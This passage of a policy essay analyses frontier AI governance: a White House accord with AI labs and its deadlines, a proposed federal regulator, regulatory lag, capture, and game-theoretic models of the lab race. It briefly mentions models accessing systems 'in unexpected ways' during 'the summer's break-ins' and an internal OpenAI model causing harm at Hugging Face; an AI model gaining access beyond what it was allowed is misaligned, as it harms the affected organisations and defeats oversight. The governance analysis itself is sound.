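The federal government has no comparable law and relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

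The Accord at first had no timetable. On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
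| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only a goal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins.

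The signatories and the White House took about nine weeks to move from general promises to commitments with dates, which is faster than most legislation. They could move quickly because nobody had to hold a vote or a public consultation. For the same reason, they can postpone or soften the commitments just as quickly, and the Accord does not specify what evidence should lead to a change. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and governments may eventually turn the measures into law, according to the text. The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its report should arrive around the time of the January deadlines.

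In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". A company that missed every deadline would be embarrassed and might displease the administration, but it would not be fined.

### A federal regulator or an industry body

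In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a binding federal system. The system would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

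Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would set minimum standards for all the frameworks and reset them in each cycle, drawing on developers' practices, government tests, independent research, and inspection findings. It could add areas of risk but not remove any of the five, because Congress would have written them into the statute.

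ARI recognises that events could move faster than this cycle. Developers would therefore file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. If that changed materially between reports, they would have four business days to report the change. These requirements are modelled on financial reporting by listed American companies.

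If a danger were imminent, a senior official could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI presents this as an improvement on current practice. It says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Such interventions are quick, but labs cannot plan for them and outsiders cannot tell whether they are based on evidence.

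The blueprint does not specify the length of the standards cycle, which would determine how adaptive the system was. ARI would never let the standards fall below the safety margin of the previous cycle. Technical requirements could relax if safety science improved, but only if the public remained equally safe. This would stop a weakened regulator from giving in to the industry, but it would also make it hard to correct an early decision to demand a large margin against a danger that later proved slight. The plan's only broad correction is that the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI also promises that no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, which would make the rules less of a deterrent to reporting.

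Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. With such a body, engineers from the labs could rewrite an outdated test within weeks, because they already have the data and no legislature would have to vote. But the labs would be helping to write standards that they have to meet themselves, and they could weaken those standards just as quickly.

American finance offers a compromise in which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes detailed rules for brokers, but the federal securities regulator must approve most changes. The regulator normally has 45 days to decide and can extend this to as many as 240. An AI body under similar supervision could propose changes quickly, but the government would make the final decision. ARI would give private bodies less power, allowing them to inspect labs under government supervision but not to write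 or interpret the standards.

### The cost of delay

Suppose that capability doubles every D months, and that a rule takes K months to change. By the time the new rule takes effect, models are more capable than when the work on it began by a factor of:

Lag = 2^(K/D)

One published value for D comes from METR, which measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 METR estimated that this time had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Its original study, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

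A delegated act changing the EU's threshold takes effect three months after adoption if nobody extends the period. With D at 4.3, the lag is a factor of 2^(3/4.3), or about 1.6. If the Commission designed the change for models that could do ten hours' work, models could do 16 hours' work by the time it took effect. Extending the period to six months raises the lag to 2.6.

| Procedure | Who decides | K in months | Lag if D is 4.3 | Lag if D is 7 |
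|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a scientific panel alert | AI Office | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| New York regulation, comment period only | Department of Financial Services | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| EU delegated act, extended | The same | 6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| New definition in California after an annual report | Legislature | 12 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
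| Full interval between reviews of the EU code | AI Office and signatories | 24 | 48 | 11 |
| A new law as slow as the AI Act | Parliament and Council | 39 | 540 | 48 |

The last row uses the time from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in July 2024, dates given in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Its exact figure is unreliable because it depends on exponential growth continuing for more than three years. The other rows leave out the time officials take to notice a problem and agree what to do, which can be the longest stage. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold on 27 July 2026, a year after France and Germany were pressing for one, adding the ordinary three months would have brought K to 15 and the lag to 11.

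To keep the lag below two, a regulator has to finish the whole process within one doubling time (D). Faster progress makes this much harder, because halving D squares the lag. The lag for the extended delegated act would rise from 2.6 to 6.9. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding uses a different measure, so it does not show that D has halved, but it suggests that 4.3 months may now be too long an estimate of D.

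The formula exaggerates the harm from delay in some cases. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities with the best available methods goes out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold. The EU's outdated threshold covers too many models, but it still covers the ones trained with the most compute.

No current regime updates its general requirements in real time. The closest any comes is an order to a single developer, and the AI Office's two-week limit covers only the decision on whether to act. ARI's emergency orders would be faster, but they would also stop a particular activity without changing the standards. To change a general rule within days, a regulator would have to write the change in advance and have it take effect automatically when a set condition is met.

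### Regulatory capture

A regulator that moves faster has less time to check what companies tell it. This increases the danger of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because frontier developers have most of the data, employ most of the people who can interpret it and often invented the tests. An official with a few weeks to revise a standard will be tempted to start from a company's draft.

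Some of this dependence is already part of European law. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private actors. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion in evaluating and reporting biological risks. Martino Lena adds that a developer decides what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that the AI Office could see what each company had decided without prescribing those decisions.

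In the United States, opponents of regulation and advocates of stricter regulation both accuse the labs of trying to capture the rules. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan for a federal law "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would damage start-ups. Sacks prefers the voluntary approach and said after the Accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

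In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that capture is most likely under voluntary approaches. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar government force, he expects evaluators inside a lab to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also expects the pay gap to weaken their independence, because an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there.

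These two complaints are compatible. An established company gains most from a rule it already follows but a newcomer would find expensive. Sacks would consider such a rule too heavy, while Karpf would consider it too light. A cutoff based on size answers much of the first complaint. ARI's plan would exempt any company that spends less than $100 million a year on training, and SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A cutoff doesn't address the second complaint, because the companies with the influence are above it.

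Defenders of cooperation reply that regulators need the labs' knowledge. Ziosi and her co-authors make this case for SB 53, which they say lets government bodies verify what companies tell them. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, similarly thinks regulators need the labs' technical input but should not let them write the rules. He also warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them.

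This reply is convincing only where there is real power to verify, and SB 53 provides no systematic check. ARI's plan does more to address the problem. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no inspector could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Inspectors would rotate between companies and face limits on taking jobs at labs they had inspected. Once private inspectors did most of the work, each area of risk would have two of them, one chosen by the government. Officials would still do some inspections themselves so they could tell when a private inspector was being lenient.

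Rules on changing jobs will be hard to apply in such a small field. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen moved into government, at the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves show that a regulator will have few experts left to hire if it bars everyone with links to the labs, and that it will have to pay its experts far more than governments usually do if it wants to keep them. The moves are not evidence that the Carnegie report was biased.

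## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A regulator that wants labs to slow down has to know why they haven't. Some labs might race even if they knew their rivals were holding back, and only a penalty or a smaller prize for winning would change their minds. Others might hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same, in which case reliable information about those rivals could be enough. Axios calls the race a classic prisoner's dilemma, which implies that labs would race even if they trusted their rivals to hold back.

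Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other or keep silent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, apply the game to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. An essay from August 2026 is titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their arguments differ less than their titles suggest, as a small worked example shows.

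### Two labs and a prize of 10

Each lab either races, developing at full speed, or paces, holding back so that safety work can keep up. Game theorists use four letters for what a player gets:

- **T**, the temptation: the lab races while its rival paces.
- **R**, the reward: both pace.
- **P**, the punishment: both race.
- **S**, the sucker's payoff: the lab paces while its rival races.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose two equally able labs compete for a prize worth 10, such as the future profits from the most capable AI systems, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize. The shares and risks below are invented.

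| Lab's move | Rival's move | Lab's share | Risk of catastrophe | Lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 50% | 5% | R = 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 |
| Race | Pace | 80% | 15% | T = 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 |
| Pace | Race | 20% | 15% | S = 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 |
| Race | Race | 50% | 30% | P = 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 |

If the rival paces, racing raises the lab's payoff from 4.75 to 6.8. If the rival races, racing raises the lab's payoff from 1.7 to 3.5. Racing is therefore dominant: it is the better move whatever the rival does. But the rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 3.5 each, when they could have had 4.75 each by pacing. The risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 30%, although neither lab has made a mistake. An agreement to pace would be worth 1.25 to each lab, but either could gain another 2.05 by breaking it while the other kept to it.

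Some people would deny that the labs do worse when both race than when both pace. If racing by either lab brought useful products sooner and so raised the prize from 10 to 14, each lab would get 0.70 × 7 = 4.9 when both race, slightly more than the 4.75 each gets when both pace. The game would then be a deadlock, in which T > P > R > S. Both labs would race and neither would want an agreement, so the case for slowing them down would have to rest on harm to other people.

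A deadlock can turn into a dilemma as risk accumulates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But each unsafe player builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. If the risk is above about 13%, both do better when both always play safe.

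### What a catastrophe costs the lab

So far a catastrophe has cost a lab only its share of the prize. The people who run the lab might also die in it, go to prison or have to live with what they had done. Let L be this further loss as the lab itself feels it, in the same units as the prize. Each payoff falls by L multiplied by the risk:

R = 4.75 − 0.05L

T = 6.8 − 0.15L

S = 1.7 − 0.15L

P = 3.5 − 0.30L

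If the rival paces, a lab gains 2.05 by racing and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile only if L is below 20.5. If the rival races too, the gain is 1.8 and the added risk is 15 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if L is below 12. The game is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 12.

When L is between 12 and 20.5, the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, though a crash is worse than losing. At L = 15, a lab gets 4.55 by racing alone, 4 if both pace, −0.55 if only its rival races and −1 if both race. It therefore does better to race if its rival paces and to pace if its rival races. In each of the two stable outcomes, one lab races and the other paces, and each lab prefers to be the one racing.

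In a game of chicken, a lab gains by appearing unable to stop. If one lab signs data centre contracts it can pay for only by staying ahead, its rival may conclude that it must give way. If both labs sign such contracts, both end up racing, which is the outcome each most wanted to avoid. An unconditional promise to pace is unwise in this game because it encourages the other lab to race.

When L is above 20.5, pacing is the dominant strategy, so no agreement is necessary. At L = 25, pacing yields 3.5 and racing 3.05 if the rival paces; if the rival races, pacing yields −2.05 and racing −4. The threshold is only about twice the value of the whole prize, and anyone who took human extinction seriously would probably put L far higher. On these numbers, such a person would slow down alone. Since the labs have not done so, either the numbers are wrong or the labs feel much less of the loss than they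 would cause.

### When one racer is as dangerous as two

The risk in the example rises from 5% to 15% to 30% as more labs race. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause the whole catastrophe, one reckless lab might be as dangerous as two. If the risk is instead 30% whenever any lab races, T becomes 5.6 − 0.30L and S becomes 1.4 − 0.30L, while R and P stay the same.

If its rival races, a lab now gains 2.1 by racing too and adds no danger, so it races however large L is. If its rival paces, the lab gains only 0.85 by racing and adds 25 points of risk, so it prefers to pace once L is above 3.4. The race is then a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, but one who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Neither lab gains by switching alone when both pace or when both race, but both labs prefer that both pace. Katzke and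 Futerman (2024) had already called the race between states a "trust dilemma" for similar reasons.

How much a lab needs to trust its rival depends on L. At L = 10, a lab should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to pace too. That threshold rises to 93% at L = 4 and falls to 19% at L = 40. A regulator could therefore help by giving labs better evidence that their rivals are pacing, or by convincing them that they would lose more in a catastrophe.

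| Game | Order of payoffs | When it arises in the example | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | L below 12 | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | L between 12 and 20.5 | One races and the other paces |
| Pacing dominant | R > T and S > P | L above 20.5 | Both pace |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | One racer as dangerous as two, L above 3.4 | Both pace, or both race |
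| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Racing raises the prize to 14, L below 0.6 | Both race and prefer it |

### The essay that denies the dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers two writers who think an agreement to stop is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any such agreement would be extremely unstable, because a party that broke it could gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can keep nuclear weapons for retaliation, but a side that refrains from building advanced AI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash therefore thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

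The essay's author, who teaches philosophy, replies with a model of two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has five premises:

1. The first superintelligence settles the contest, because it can defeat or prevent any later one.
2. A winner that keeps control of its AI gains W, and the loser loses the same amount.
3. If both sides build, each has an even chance of being first.
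4. With probability q, the winner loses control, and both sides then suffer a loss of D.
5. If neither side builds, nothing happens.

The four payoffs follow:

R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

Building when the rival also builds (P) is better than pausing alone (S) unless doom is certain, so a side that expects its rival to build should build as well. A joint pause (R) is better than both sides building if there is any danger at all. Whether building alone (T) is better than a joint pause depends on q, the probability of doom. When q is above W / (W + D), building alone is worse and the game is a stag hunt.

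If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%, which is Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. The essay concludes that, given the lab leaders' own beliefs, an agreement could hold once each side was sure that the other was complying. Assuring each side and verifying compliance would then be harder than enforcing the agreement.

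The algebra is right, but it does not support the flat denial in the title. The model is a prisoner's dilemma whenever q is below the crossover, as the essay acknowledges. The result also depends heavily on the second premise, that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Under that premise, two racers gain nothing on average and still risk doom. Suppose instead that winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and doom −9. The game is then a deadlock for q below 2.7%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above that. The essay treats the deadlock as a minor complication, but companies selling a useful product could well both profit from a race.

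Another difficulty, which a reader of the essay raised, is that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see the choice as building it soon or dying. For that person, W is very large and "nothing happens" is a bad outcome. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't think this way but lab chief executives very well might.

### How RAND reaches the dilemma

Abraham and colleagues model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance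 falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the catastrophic risk.

When both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating alone pays when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, it equals 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4, and if c is higher it is what the RAND paper calls a coordination game, with the payoff order of a stag hunt. Despite the paper's title, the dilemma is only one of two possible results, and the paper does not estimate A, B, x or c, so it doesn't show which applies. The paper predicts that countries will keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and can verify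 each other's commitments.

RAND and the essay agree on most of the structure. In both, racing is the best reply to racing, and enough danger turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. They differ on what happens if both sides hold back. In the essay, nobody builds the technology, so a side tempted to defect compares winning with the status quo, and how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether the game is a dilemma. In the RAND model, somebody always develops AGI and restraint only makes it safer, so the gap between first and second place directly affects the decision. RAND's assumption better fits a proposal to pace development, while the essay's better fits a complete halt.

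Neither model produces a game of chicken under its main assumptions. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic because in their model it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. This requirement follows from their assumption that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, and they acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk.

Suppose the second racer lowers both countries' payoffs by a further d. Accelerating against a cautious rival is still worthwhile if c is less than 2.4, but accelerating against a racing rival is now worthwhile only if d is less than 2.4. If c is 1 and d is 3, the game is chicken, although the slower country is still less likely to win. Whether chicken is possible therefore depends on how much danger the second racer adds, and neither model provides evidence on that.

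### Stopping a race that has already begun

RAND examines what two countries would choose before the race starts. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers a race already under way, in which each player assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy AGI. Waiting then offers no protection, because a catastrophe is just as bad if the rival causes it.

Suppose the prize is 10, the first to deploy takes 80% of it, deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses D. The first player expects 0.7 × 8 − 0.3D − 1, or 4.6 − 0.3D. The second expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3D, or 1.4 − 0.3D. Going first is therefore better by 3.2, however large D is. At D = 20, going first is worth −1.4 and going second is worth −4.6, so a player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region" and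 shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

In a stag hunt, this result and the essay's claim that a worse catastrophe makes an agreement easier can both be right, because they concern different choices. Tan compares P with S, which determines whether a player should stop while its rival continues. The essay compares R with T, which determines whether a joint pause would last once both sides had begun it. Fear of catastrophe would not lead either lab to stop first, but it could keep both from restarting after they had stopped together. Tan's result also depends on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. In the original example, where a second racer adds 15 points of risk, a lab facing a large enough loss would stop even if its rival carried on.

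Fear can even speed up the race if each lab thinks its rival is more careless. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to D times the difference between the lab's own chance of a safe outcome and its rival's. If a lab believes it is five percentage points safer, the premium is 1 when D is 20 and 5 when D is 100. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest, but each may sincerely believe it.

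### What the dispute turns on

The labs' behaviour does not show which game they are in, because mutual racing is a stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people may race even when it is not in their interest, like cities hurrying to pull in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing what is inside. The employees who asked in July for the means to slow down together gave some evidence against a deadlock, though they spoke for themselves, not their companies.

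A verbal description of a risk is not enough to identify the game either. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 multi-party AI risks to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three on average. They told the model to be inclusive, which may have raised the average, but the result is still a reason not to choose a game from a description alone.

Much of the disagreement is about how much risk racing adds. A chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might think pacing would lower it only to 9%. If the risks in the two-lab example were 5%, 6% and 7% instead of 5%, 15% and 30%, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until L reached 277. The lab leaders' public estimates of risk are therefore weak evidence that they would accept a slower pace, because they do not include how much a slower pace would reduce the risk.

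The answer also depends on how much of the harm the decision-maker bears. Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to the world and a lab bears 1% of it, L is 10 and the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the lab bears 3%, L is 30 and pacing is its dominant strategy. A company can lose no more than it owns, so L may be small for disasters that its leaders would survive, however many other people suffer, but this doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill the leaders too.

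Finally, the labs may care more or less about coming second. In the original example with L at zero, a lone racer wins 80% of the prize. Pacing would be dominant if that share were less than about 56%. Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which could be true if the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control. The present market looks less extreme. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities spread widely within a year, which suggests that a lab in second place can recover. But when the leading models are nearly indistinguishable, a small lead may win many customers. The contest for the prize is only one cause of racing. In an illustrative model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the contest accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and for 44% when that chance is 25%.

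Labs may also give different answers and so play different games against each other. If one lab feels a loss of 25 and its rival a loss of 5, the first paces whatever its rival does, and the second races. The risk of catastrophe is then 15%, and the more careful lab has only a fifth of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar result between states when the leader fears catastrophe and the state behind sees a chance to overtake. In such a case an agreement based on trust alone would fail, because the less careful lab would still gain by breaking its promise while the other kept to the agreement.

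## How competition sets the speed of development

A lab can slow down for a few months and then speed up again, rather than choosing once between racing and pacing. It also decides how much testing to skip and how much computing power to give to research. Several economists and philosophers have modelled these choices. In their models, the speed of a race depends on the number of labs and on what each lab knows about the others, but the models lead to conflicting advice on both.

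### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level once, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

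Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is ε × se/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

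s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

Adding a team makes each team less careful because a team's carelessness harms it only when it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. The gain from cutting corners stays the same. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Knowledge changes who takes the risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety most when that capability is low. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a large lead it can afford to be careful, but if the two are almost level it takes hardly any precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

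| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Which of the other two cases is safer varies. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the third row, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the last two rows show an exception when teams know only their own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. The usual rule still holds when everything is public, because five teams are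 more likely than two to have a close contest at the top.

The model's weakest assumption is that each team chooses only once, so no team can see a rival hold back and respond by holding back too. The model also excludes luck, since the team with the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep most of this structure but sometimes let the weaker side win. Two states compete, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the maximum safety investment. When m is close to zero, reducing safety investment barely improves a state's chance of winning, and both states stay safe.

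In this model, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut safety drastically if they discover a narrow one. In the example the paper plots, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that public knowledge is worse between bitter rivals, and that result therefore depends partly on its assumption that even the smallest lead is decisive.

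The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but he never proved it. American officials believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, which everyone could see, sped up competition by showing the Americans that a close rival was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

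The leading labs' public models are already close in ability, so better information would probably reveal a near tie more often than a wide gap. The danger of a near tie depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. The paper suggests that decisiveness rises as researchers become more certain how to reach their goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it put speed first.

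Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to frontier AI, since a lab can cause harm without winning, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face with an internal model.

### Keeping pace with safety

Labs can watch their rivals and change speed in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this with two labs that care only about profit. At every moment each lab chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than a lab's top speed. There is no danger while the leading lab's capability is at or below the threshold. Once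 it is above, a disaster that would end both labs' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the lab gets further above the threshold.

The paper describes a pattern of behaviour that keeps development safe if the labs start close enough to the threshold:

- **A lab that is behind** races until it catches up.
- **A lab that is ahead** races up to the threshold and then moves along it at speed g. If it is already above the threshold, it pauses until safety or its rival catches up, sometimes after racing a little further first. If safety is too far behind, it never pauses.
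- **Tied labs** race below the threshold and keep to speed g along it. Above it they pause, unless they are so far above that waiting would cost more than the risk.

Whether this pattern can last depends on how the danger compares with the profits the labs give up. Suppose that racing makes a lab's own profits grow by 30% a year, that a rival's racing shrinks them by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both labs pace, each gives up half of the net 10% growth, or 5 points a year. A lab that slows down while its rival's speed stays the same gives up half of 30%, or 15 points. If the danger above the threshold is constant, three cases follow:

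| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| From 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not mutual racing |

In the middle case, the labs would face a prisoner's dilemma if each had to choose once and permanently. At a yearly risk of 10%, a lab that races against a pacing rival gains 15 points of growth for 10 points of risk. If both race, each gains only 5 points of growth for the same risk. Both labs can keep pacing because they can respond to each other. Each paces as long as the other does, and races permanently if the other starts racing. But if both are already racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

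Two lab leaders have described their position in similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was inclined to support a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Leaders can say such things without giving anything up, so these statements are only weak evidence that the labs are in the middle case.

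Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3%, because the labs would have to give up only a tenth of their speed.

Labs have less reason to pause the longer safety takes to catch up, because the models they have already built remain above the threshold and the danger continues during the pause. With a yearly risk of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, tied labs in the example would pause if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years, and would keep racing if it needed longer.

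### How a hidden lead undermines pacing

A lab's newest models may exist for months before rivals learn what they can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A lab that secretly starts racing can do so for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built. Pacing in the middle case lasts only if the lag is short enough.

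The lower the danger, the shorter the lag must be for pacing to survive. With the same invented figures, pacing survives a lag of almost six years when the yearly risk is 10%, about one year when it is 6%, and only six months when it is 5.5%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when labs gain only slightly more from pacing than from racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by revealing internal progress before deployment.

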